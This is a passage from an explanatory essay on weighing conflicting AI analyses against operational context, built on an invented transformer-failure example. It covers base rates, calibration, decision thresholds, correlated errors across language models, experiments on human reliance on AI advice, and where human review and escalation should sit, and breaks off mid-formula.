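# Combining conflicting AI analyses with operational context, and deciding where human oversight belongs

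## The decision problem and the terms it needs

An AI analysis is an output about one case that a person may use in a decision: a probability, a label, a ranking or a recommended action. Organisations increasingly hold two or more analyses of the same case, and these sometimes conflict. The person who has to act may also know the operational context, meaning facts about the present situation that no system received. Combining conflicting analyses with this context involves both probability and how people treat advice. Organisations must also decide at which points a person should check an AI system's work.

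### An invented example: one transformer, two forecasts

In an invented example, an alarm sounds on a large transformer, and a grid operator must decide whether to take the transformer out of service. According to the utility's records, 10% of such alarms precede a failure. Two AI systems analyse the alarm. System A uses oil temperature and estimates a 70% probability of failure, while System B uses load and sound and estimates 20%. Taking the transformer out of service costs 1 unit, and a failure in service costs 4. The operator also knows that a maintenance crew replaced the temperature sensor that morning, but neither system received this information.

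The numbers are made up, but the setting is close to real practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, use predictive maintenance for an industrial generator as the worked example in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They want operators involved in the decision because operators supply context, and they advise training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what a person on site can see and hear. The operator in the example here could likewise ask someone at the substation for a hand-held temperature reading.

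### Base rate and calibration

The base rate is how often the event happens in cases of this kind, before considering any case-specific evidence. In the invented example it is 10%, the figure the operator would have to work from if both systems were down. System B's output of 20% is twice the base rate, even though it seems reassuring beside 70%.

Base rates matter just as much for judging a system's warnings. Suppose the utility has records of 1,000 alarms, 100 of which preceded a failure. A detector flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. It catches 90% of the failures, but half of its 180 warnings are false. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell operators to learn how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

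A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur, so about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out true. The utility could test System A by checking 200 past alarms it had rated at 70%. If about 140 preceded a failure, System A is calibrated at that level; if only 80 did, it overstates the danger.

Two calibrated systems can disagree about the same transformer. System A's 70% is the rate among alarms with similar oil temperatures, while System B's 20% is the rate among alarms with similar load and sound, and this transformer's alarm belongs to both groups. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that either system is faulty, and the right combined figure depends on how much their evidence and errors overlap.

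A good calibration record is also limited to past conditions, and this morning's may differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns military commanders that AI systems are prone to fail in settings meaningfully different from their training data. A new sensor may or may not be such a change, and how much it should change the 70% depends on how often new sensors give wrong readings.

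### The decision threshold

Deciding whether to act on a probability of failure, *p*, also requires the loss from a failure, *L*, and the cost of the precaution, *C*. Leaving the transformer in service has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, while taking it out costs *C* whether or not it would have failed. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a note on the value of weather forecasts to their users, give the rule that one should act when *pL* exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. In the invented example, *C*/*L* is 1/4, so the decision threshold is 25%.

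| Probability used (invented example) | Expected cost of leaving it in service | Cost of taking it out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 10% | 0.4 | 1 | Leave in service |
| System B, 20% | 0.8 | 1 | Leave in service |
| Threshold, 25% | 1.0 | 1 | No difference |
| System A, 70% | 2.8 | 1 | Take out |

The conflict matters because 70% and 20% lie on opposite sides of 25%. If System B had put the probability at 40%, either output alone would have justified the outage, and the operator could have ordered it without working out which system was more accurate.

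Medicine has used the same idea since Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to clinical decisions in 1975 (*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*). Thresholds vary widely with what is at stake. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a clinician may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where clinicians want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

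Pauker and Kassirer's version is more general than *C*/*L*. *The threshold model revisited* describes it as giving each of the four outcomes (act or don't act, disease or no disease) its own value and setting the threshold at the probability where acting and not acting are equally good. That probability is *H*/(*H* + *B*), where *H* is the net harm of acting needlessly and *B* is the net benefit of acting when the event is coming. For the transformer, *H* is 1 and *B* is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives 25% again. The general form is useful when the precaution works imperfectly. If taking the transformer out prevented only half of the damage, *B* would fall to 1 and the threshold would rise to 50%.

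Acting at a low threshold means accepting many false alarms. When the operator orders outages at a calibrated 25% probability of failure, three in four will prove unnecessary. These false alarms don't indicate bad judgment, because four outages cost 4 units, the same as the one failure they prevent would have cost.

Whoever bears the costs should set the threshold for acting, but an output that shows only a label can hide that threshold. NCEP's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather service's prediction centres, makes this point about single forecasts. It explains that a user who receives only a yes-or-no prediction has no choice but to act when the model predicts harm, whereas a probability lets users act at the level that suits their own costs. If System A's vendor had set it to display "take out of service" above 50%, the vendor's threshold would have replaced the utility's.

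Palmer and Richardson also provide a way to set an upper limit on the value of better information. They score a forecast on a scale where 0 is the value to a user who knows only the base rate and 1 is the value to a user with a perfect forecast. In the invented example, the base-rate user never orders an outage, since 10% is below 25%, and loses an average of 0.4 units per alarm. The user with a perfect forecast orders an outage only in the 10% of cases that would fail, and loses an average of 0.1 units per alarm. On these numbers, the two AI systems and the operator's attention together can be worth at most the difference, 0.3 units per alarm. A forecast can also score below 0, in which case Palmer and Richardson advise ignoring it and deciding from the base rate.

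### How a person can use or misuse the outputs

In an advisor arrangement, the AI makes a recommendation and a person sees it before making the decision. An operator who reads the two outputs and then decides is working in this arrangement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to earlier research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides how to use the advice.

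*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines two errors that people in this position can make. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, as when the oil is cool but the new sensor reads high, and the operator orders the outage because the screen shows 70%. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when the oil is overheating and the operator dismisses the warning because the sensor is new. The same piece of operational context, here that the sensor is new, can prevent one error and cause the other.

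A narrower definition depends on what the person thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct initial decision for wrong advice. Its equivalent of under-reliance occurs when someone starts out wrong and rejects correct advice. If the person and the system agreed from the start, nobody can infer reliance. A utility that doesn't record the operator's view before showing the AI outputs therefore cannot tell later whether the operator relied on them or already agreed with them.

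Both definitions work better for advice that is clearly right or wrong than for probabilities. If System B estimates a 20% chance that the transformer will fail, and it does fail, that alone does not show that System B made an error, because one in five such transformers should fail. Judging reliance on probabilities therefore requires many cases.

An override is a human decision that departs from the AI output. When two systems conflict, any decision departs from one output or the other, so the term is informative only once the organisation has settled which output, or which combination, it would act on if no person intervened. For example, if the utility normally acts on System A alone, the operator who keeps the transformer in service because of the sensor is overriding System A.

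### When a person should see the case at all

The operator faces a problem of judgment. She must decide what to conclude and do, given forecasts of 70% and 20%, a base rate and a new sensor. The utility must design the oversight, choosing whether a person reviews the rule that sets the threshold, the week's outage plan, each outage order, only the unusual cases, or the log afterwards. Solving the operator's problem does not solve the utility's, because she may weigh the two forecasts well and still add little if the utility asks her about every alarm, or asks too late to change anything.

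Escalation means sending a case to a person instead of letting the system settle it. In the invented example, the utility's software might order or decline outages by itself and call the operator only when the outputs of Systems A and B fall on opposite sides of 25%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that software acting on its own escalate a case if the estimated probability of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. This general rule is easy to apply, but none of its three conditions accounts for facts the system never received. System A would output 70% with either the old sensor or the new one. The operator knows the sensor was replaced, but her knowledge can't affect the decision if she never sees the case.

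Oversight also depends on what the person can do with an escalated case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of human check in Amazon Web Services' Bedrock Agents. One asks the user to confirm a proposed action. The other returns control to the operator, who can change the action's parameters or add context before it runs. With only a confirm button, the grid operator could block an outage order but could not enter the reason.

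### Why the problem is now common

Conflicting analyses have become easy to obtain. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announces Council, a feature that gives the same research question to an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model at the same time. Each writes a complete report, and a third model summarises where the two agree and diverge. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* describes a similar product that sends one query to three models and tabulates their differences. Microsoft's help page leaves the decision to users, suggesting that they compare the perspectives and then choose an output or combine them.

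The design problem has grown with AI agents, systems that plan a step towards a goal, carry it out with software tools, observe the result and repeat. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among the failures it examines oversight that reaches capacity before people can intervene. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts in its coding agent require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

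Asking a person about everything is therefore a poor default. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) frames the task as deciding when software should pause for review and when to carry on, and notes that reviews can get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. The operator in the invented example might spend half an hour on one transformer alarm, long enough to phone the substation about the sensor. If she received 240 such requests in an eight-hour shift, she would have two minutes for each.

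## Finding out why the AI systems disagree

In the invented example, the operator can use five checks to find out how much of the gap between System A's 70% and System B's 20% is a real conflict. The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The early ones need only documentation and input logs, but the later ones need records of past cases, so the utility should do as much of this work as it can before an alarm sounds.

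### Five checks, in order

The operator should first check whether the systems answered the same question about the same period. If System A gave a 70% chance of failure within thirty days and System B gave a 20% chance within one day, both could be right, because a transformer that fails within a day also fails within thirty. If the periods were swapped, they could not both be right, because the probability of failure within thirty days can't be lower than the probability within one day. The operator should also check how each developer defines failure, since one may count any forced outage and another only damage to the windings. If the questions differ, she should use the output that matches her decision or obtain the other on the same terms, but should not average them. Written analyses can also differ without conflicting. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testbed that runs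 many language models on the same software task, notes that two different outputs can both meet the requirements. In the invented example, both systems forecast the same event over the same period, so the conflict remains.

The next step is to compare the inputs. If System B's load figures stopped at midnight while System A's temperature reading is ten minutes old, someone should rerun System B on current figures before interpreting the disagreement. Inputs that differ by design, as those of Systems A and B do, need no such correction, because the difference makes the second system worth having. With language models, the usual problem is a missing document. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. Of the ten multiple-choice questions that nearly all the models got wrong, two concerned a resolution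 whose text the prompt did not include, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that postdated the models' training data. The remedy is to supply the document and ask again. For the transformer, this check points to the replaced sensor, which feeds only System A, and that is a reason to request a hand-held reading.

Systems that display only labels can appear to disagree when their estimates are almost the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that assign probabilities of 49% and 51% to the same answer. A 50% cut-off turns these into opposite labels. Labels can also hide a conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions but put one individual's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. Under the utility's 25% threshold, those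 estimates would lead to opposite decisions. In both situations, the organisation should obtain the probabilities and apply its own threshold.

A gap between probabilities may still come from one system's tendency to overstate them. Testing each system's calibration on similar cases can show this, though both systems can be miscalibrated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and all three leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A system's good record at another organisation is only weak evidence that it will be reliable elsewhere. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that the match between AI and human marks was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

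When the utility's own records show that a system is miscalibrated, the utility should replace the stated figure with the observed one. If half of the alarms that System A rated near 70% preceded a failure, the operator should read its 70% as 50%. This correction requires enough cases. If the true failure rate is 70%, the expected number of failures among 20 alarms is 14, give or take about 2, so a count of 11 is weak evidence of overstatement. Among 200 alarms, the expected number is 140, give or take about 6, so a count of 110 would be strong evidence.

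Finally, the case may lie outside what one of the systems was built for. CSET advises commanders to ask whether a system's scope is well defined and whether its training data support its conclusions, and warns that flexible systems without clear use cases can confuse operators. Suppose System B's developer used only records from fan-cooled transformers, and this transformer is water-cooled. System B's 20% would then be irrelevant, so the operator should exclude it entirely rather than give it half weight, and decide from the other system's output and the base rate. If the case is outside both systems' scope, she should rely on the base rate and whatever she can learn from an inspection.

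### Why equally accurate models differ on single cases

A disagreement can remain after all five checks, because training data constrain a model's overall error rate much more tightly than they constrain which cases it gets wrong.

AI systems can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual cases. For an experiment on human advice-taking, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, needed AI advisors of equal quality that made different predictions. They trained a collection of decision trees (models that classify a case by a series of yes-or-no splits) on 500 cases and kept only those that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. Between 30 and 36 trees qualified, and their predictions on individual cases varied. Each tree was wrong on 15 test cases, so two trees would never disagree if all their errors coincided, and would disagree on 30 of the 50 cases if none did.

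*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduces the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where competing models of nearly equal quality make conflicting predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants used to predict reoffending, a model 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice among competing models affected the predictions for 44%.

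For a defendant in that 44%, the label depends partly on which of several defensible models the agency happened to adopt. The agency can't justify the label by citing its model's accuracy, because another model with almost the same accuracy gives the opposite label, perhaps with a contradictory explanation. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same problem in medicine, where models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. Some patients were affected more than others, and larger models reduced the conflict because they were more accurate.

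Such a conflict shows that the available data do not settle this person's case. The organisation does better to look for evidence neither model had, such as a repeated test or a conversation with the person, because picking the model it prefers would conceal the uncertainty.

### What agreement is worth

Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. Two hypothetical systems, A and B, are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question over 1,000 cases, so each makes 100 errors. How reliable their agreement is depends on how many of those errors fall on the same cases.

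| Invented example, 1,000 cases | Independent errors | B also wrong on 60% of A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only A wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only B wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong, so they agree | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 10 of 820, or 1.2% | 60 of 920, or 6.5% |

If the two systems' errors are independent, the systems disagree on 90 of A's 100 errors, and an answer they agree on is wrong 1.2% of the time. With the larger overlap, they disagree on only 40 of those errors, and an agreed answer is wrong 6.5% of the time. System A alone is wrong 10% of the time, so B's agreement still lowers the chance of error, but by less than a user who assumed independence would expect.

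You can't tell the difference from the rate of agreement. Goel and colleagues point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of cases just because both are usually right. The second pair in the table agrees more often than the first (920 cases against 820), but its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Published studies often report overlap as a correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two systems err on exactly the same cases. Two systems of equal accuracy *a* are both wrong on a share (1 − *a*)² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*) of cases. If *a* is 0.9, the 60 shared errors in the table correspond to a ρ of about 0.56.

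The number of possible wrong answers also affects whether disagreement reveals an error. Two systems that are both wrong must agree on a yes-or-no question, but they may differ when there are many possible wrong answers, which warns the user. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had a panel of models from different developers solve the same problems separately. The whole panel never gave the same wrong answer on 60 competition mathematics problems with numerical answers, but it did on 3% of graduate science questions and on 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with mostly ten options per question.

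### How often language models share their errors

In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, where random choice among wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%.

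These percentages cover only cases where both models failed, so they are not the 60% in the invented table. The two quantities multiply. If B errs on 60 of A's 100 errors and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those, 36 errors look like agreement and the other 24 appear as a conflict between two wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for a shared developer. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more matching, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. On Hugging Face, a shared developer had the stronger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy. Using a measure that accounts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes grew more similar as models became more capable.

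Results from 2026 on newer models are mostly similar. Manrique and colleagues found that models that failed a question on Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When they grouped the 15 models by how often their answers matched, the groups reflected ability more than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding a second vendor may therefore provide little independence.

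Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

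*Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, found a correlation of 0.53 between models of different families and 0.67 within a family. By the formula, if A and B are each 90% accurate, B shares about 45 of A's 100 errors at a correlation of 0.39, 58 at 0.53 and 70 at 0.67. The invented figure of 60 is therefore realistic, though Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of items and their errors may overlap differently on easier work.

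Estimates of quantities show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation falls to between 0.64 and 0.67 when extreme items are given less weight. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three forecasting models, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because he measured each error against an outcome of 0 or 1. Two excellent forecasters who both gave a 30% chance to an event that then happened would have identical errors of 70 percentage points.

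In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the main challenge to this literature, which is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they added question difficulty to the statistical baseline, the excess correlation on the same two leaderboards shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so when the models are similar, their shared blind spots look like hard questions. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models looked almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, and their correlation emerged as other developers' models were added. Kohli had instead measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured that way explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, so some questions may be hard for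 models but not for people.

The cause of shared errors matters for choosing a remedy but not for deciding how far to trust an agreed answer, since 60 shared errors pass unnoticed whatever their cause. A more different second system can help with shared blind spots but can do little about cases that are hard for any system. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers some help in choosing one. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' open-ended answers. On ten separate tests, the pairs with the least in common had about half as much above-chance overlap in errors as the pairs with the most in common. Differences in the meaning of the answers alone predicted almost nothing. The overall association was modest, and even the most dissimilar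 pairs shared errors more often than expected by chance.

Shared errors also affect people who are assessed by several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants, ranked by a language model. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) also cites work by Gorecki and Hardt that found such exclusion without recourse to be rare. Still, an applicant can lose out when models disagree, because the result depends on which model an employer bought. Applicants can also lose out when models share a mistake, because applying to another employer leads to the same error.

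### What disagreement can and cannot signal

When two AI systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In both columns of the invented table, A is right in exactly half of the disagreements. Disagreement is good for finding confident mistakes, which a model's own confidence score will miss. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) makes this the main argument for using a second model. In the testbed in *Beyond Leaderboards*, for example, a faulty translation had passed as correct until a second model, which was tried only to save money, produced a different result.

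The second opinion has to come from a system that can make different mistakes. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared two copies of one small model that stored their numbers at different precision. Using disagreement between the copies alongside the model's own uncertainty was only slightly better for finding errors than using the uncertainty alone. Asking again with the answer options in a different order helped more.

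Adding more systems exposes more errors but also flags more questions for review. In the Colombian test, all but 5 of the 305 multiple-choice questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models. Sending a question to a lawyer whenever any model disagreed would have caught at least 24 of the best model's 29 errors, but the lawyer would have had to review at least 205 questions, two-thirds of the total.

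When the AI systems disagree, the most useful next step is to get evidence from a different kind of procedure. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification procedure. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on votes that split 4–3, and when the vote wasn't close, the panel could skip the procedure without changing any result. For the transformer, the hand-held temperature reading provides this kind of evidence.

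Agreement between the systems is a much less trustworthy signal than disagreement. In the invented example with overlapping errors, a reviewer who checks disagreements finds one of A's errors in every two cases, while a reviewer who checks agreed answers finds one in about fifteen. Yet the agreed answers contain 60 of A's 100 errors, and people are least inclined to question them. Tsuchiya and Baba found that high consensus among AI advisors encouraged over-reliance. An organisation can estimate its own exposure by counting how many of A's errors B shared in past cases with known outcomes.

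Agreement among all the systems can even point to an error in the records. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and found that six had a faulty answer key or more than one correct option. But comparing outputs cannot reveal a fact that every system lacks. If the new sensor had fed both systems and read high, both would have forecast a failure, and nothing on the screen would have prompted the operator to phone the substation.

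## How people handle conflicting advice, and why separate judgments help

An operator who sees 70% from one system and 20% from the other can follow either one or choose a number in between. Experiments suggest that conflict mainly changes how readily people follow AI advice, and does much less to help them spot which advice is wrong. Alternatively, one person can judge the case before seeing any AI output, and a second person steps in only if the first person and the AI disagree. This has fairly consistently worked better than showing people the AI's advice before they decide. Whether it works better than the AI alone depends on how accurate the people are.

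### What people do with a panel of AI advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people use several AI advisors at once, with 348 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. In the main study, 260 of them worked with one, three or five advisors, each a decision tree with 70% accuracy. Each participant did one of three tasks, predicting whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants made a first prediction, read every advisor's prediction with a short explanation worded by GPT-4o, and then gave a final answer.

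Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one advisor and 73.7% with three, a statistically significant gain. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one advisor to 68% with three. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisors gave no significant gain over one on any task, but this is weak evidence that five don't help, because each group had only 26 to 32 people and the gain on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). The study supports stopping at three only in the sense that nobody has shown any benefit from using five, and it doesn't show that using five does harm.

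How the panel voted had a much larger effect than its size. When all three advisors gave the wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it only 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one advisor disagreed with the wrong majority, these participants kept their answer 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. Participants therefore over-relied on the panel, meaning they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice, about twice as often when it was unanimous.

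A dissenting advisor made participants less likely to switch to the majority's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the majority was right and the participant had started out wrong, a dissenter cut the share who switched from 90% to 46% on the income task, with smaller falls on the other two. Among all the cases where the participant first disagreed with the majority, final accuracy was no better with a dissenter on any task, and it was significantly worse on the income task (51% with a dissenter, 57% without).

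The five-advisor panels show the same pattern in finer steps.

| Task | What participants did | Vote 5–0 | Vote 4–1 | Vote 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Switched to a correct majority | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Income | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending | Switched to a correct majority | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Reoffending | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | 58% | 50% | 84% |
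| Dating | Switched to a correct majority | 63% | 43% | 24% |
| Dating | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | 44% | 62% | 67% |

The figures for how often participants kept a correct answer are noisy, because few participants saw many cases where they were right and the whole panel was wrong. The only significant difference on that measure was between 5–0 and 3–2 votes on the income task. A single dissenter in a panel of five did significantly reduce how often participants switched answers on the reoffending and dating tasks. Advice with a 4–1 vote still raised accuracy above participants' first answers on all three tasks, but advice with a 3–2 vote did not raise it on any of them.

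Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the failure of 3–2 votes to confusion and overload. Some participants did report being confused, but much of the result has a simpler explanation. Opposing votes from equally accurate, independent advisors cancel out, so a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single advisor. A 4–1 majority would be right 93% of the time and a unanimous five almost 99%. The trees all came from one collection and surely shared errors, so the true figures are lower. Participants who were already right 64% of the time had little to gain from a near-even split, however well they handled it.

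Participants may still have undervalued the advice of a narrow majority. On the income task, they switched to correct advice 59% of the time when it came from a single advisor and 31% of the time when it came from a 3–2 majority. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 3.79 to 3.17 after a 3–2 vote on the income task and rose from 4.16 to 4.59 after a unanimous one. But confidence isn't a reliable guide to whether advice has helped, since it also fell after 2–1 votes, even though accuracy improved.

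These results come from online workers in Asia making quick predictions about strangers, partly from decades-old American data. The workers had nothing at stake beyond a small fixed payment, and they had to pass a check that they had read each explanation, which few workplaces require. An operator with ten years' experience of transformers might be better at resisting a unanimous panel. Her advisors might also be much more than 70% accurate, in which case following them would more often be right.

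### What a second opinion does

An earlier study, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), found that an extra opinion can lower over-reliance while raising under-reliance. Its three experiments, on an American crowdsourcing platform, had 428, 516 and 336 participants. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. They saw the model's answer from the start, so the study counted any agreement with a wrong answer as over-reliance and any disagreement with a right one as under-reliance.

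In the first experiment, some participants also saw another worker's answer on every review. This reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. When the other worker usually agreed with the model, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. But the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so per 100 reviews the second opinion would prevent about 3 errors and cause between 4 and 5. On these figures, showing it on every review would reduce errors only if the model were right less than about 66% of the time.

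Many of the second opinions were also poor. The workers Lu and colleagues chose for low agreement with the AI matched it on only 30% of reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, those workers can't have been right on more than 55%. People who moved away from the AI after seeing such answers were often following opinions little better than guesses.

The second experiment is closer to the situation of an operator with two systems. Some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model, although they saw the same human answers as before. The stated source made no significant difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than among participants who saw only the first model's answer.

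In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked to request one, and only a little over a third did. Under-reliance still rose across everyone who had the option. Results were better among the 31 people who made at least one request and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Their over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar participants without the option, and their under-reliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but this difference was not significant. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't in ways that matching on age or education misses, so this result is only a reason to test offering second opinions on request.

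Another reason for caution about all three experiments is that hardly anyone can have read the reviews in full. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds, or under nine seconds per review. The results describe people who skim a case and rely on the labels beside it. Reviewers with a long queue may work this way, but the results are a poor guide to how an operator would handle an alarm given half an hour.

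### Judging separately, with a tie-breaker

Both studies required one person to look at the advice and work out which part was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure that avoids this, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if they differ, a tie-breaker judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final. Breast screening programmes use a related procedure when two readers differ.

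Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker arrangement with the advisor arrangement using 10 existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks include diagnosing skin lesions from images, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines and predicting rearrest. Each dataset includes decisions people made with AI advice and decisions they made without it. The researchers simulated the tie-breaker arrangement by pairing the unaided decisions with each other and with the AI's answers in every possible combination.

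The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27, though the intervals for four individual datasets included zero. The arrangement found more of the positive cases (cancers or deepfakes, for example) in every dataset, and correctly cleared more of the negative cases in half of them. An organisation for which misses are worse than false alarms, as in the transformer example, should look at accuracy on positive and negative cases separately as well as at overall accuracy.

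The tie-breaker arrangement was usually more accurate than the advisor arrangement even when the AI explained its answers. Four of the datasets included versions with explanations, 16 in all. The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in 2 and less accurate in 3. Those 3 all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and could hardly be useful as tie-breakers.

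The extra accuracy requires extra labour. The tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases according to the paper's main results, though its table gives 20% for the expert colonoscopists. On average, people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Gaining 4.45 correct decisions per 100 cases therefore took about 33 additional human judgments, or between seven and eight for each additional correct decision. The advisor arrangement used one person throughout, so part of its disadvantage comes from using less human effort.

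That extra effort is best spent on having the strongest people break ties. For people in the weakest third on a task, adding a tie-breaker from the strongest third was 17 points more accurate than giving them AI advice. For people in the strongest third, the gain was 5.6 points. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and reserve a senior doctor for the disputed ones.

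### What happened when person and AI disagreed

Tie-breakers sided with the AI more often than people in the advisor arrangement did, whether the AI was right or wrong. When correct AI advice contradicted their own view, advised people adopted it in 34% of cases, whereas tie-breakers sided with the correct AI in 71%. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, and tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

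This goes against a common worry about AI advice. In these datasets, people who had formed their own view changed it too seldom. They were also not very good at choosing when to change it, since they accepted 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice. Berger and colleagues separate these two weaknesses with signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well someone tells two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. Applied to advice, it uses the rate at which people accept correct advice (HR) and the rate at which they accept wrong advice (FAR), each converted by *z* into a position on the bell curve:

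- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)
- bias against advice: *c* = −½[*z*(HR) + *z*(FAR)]

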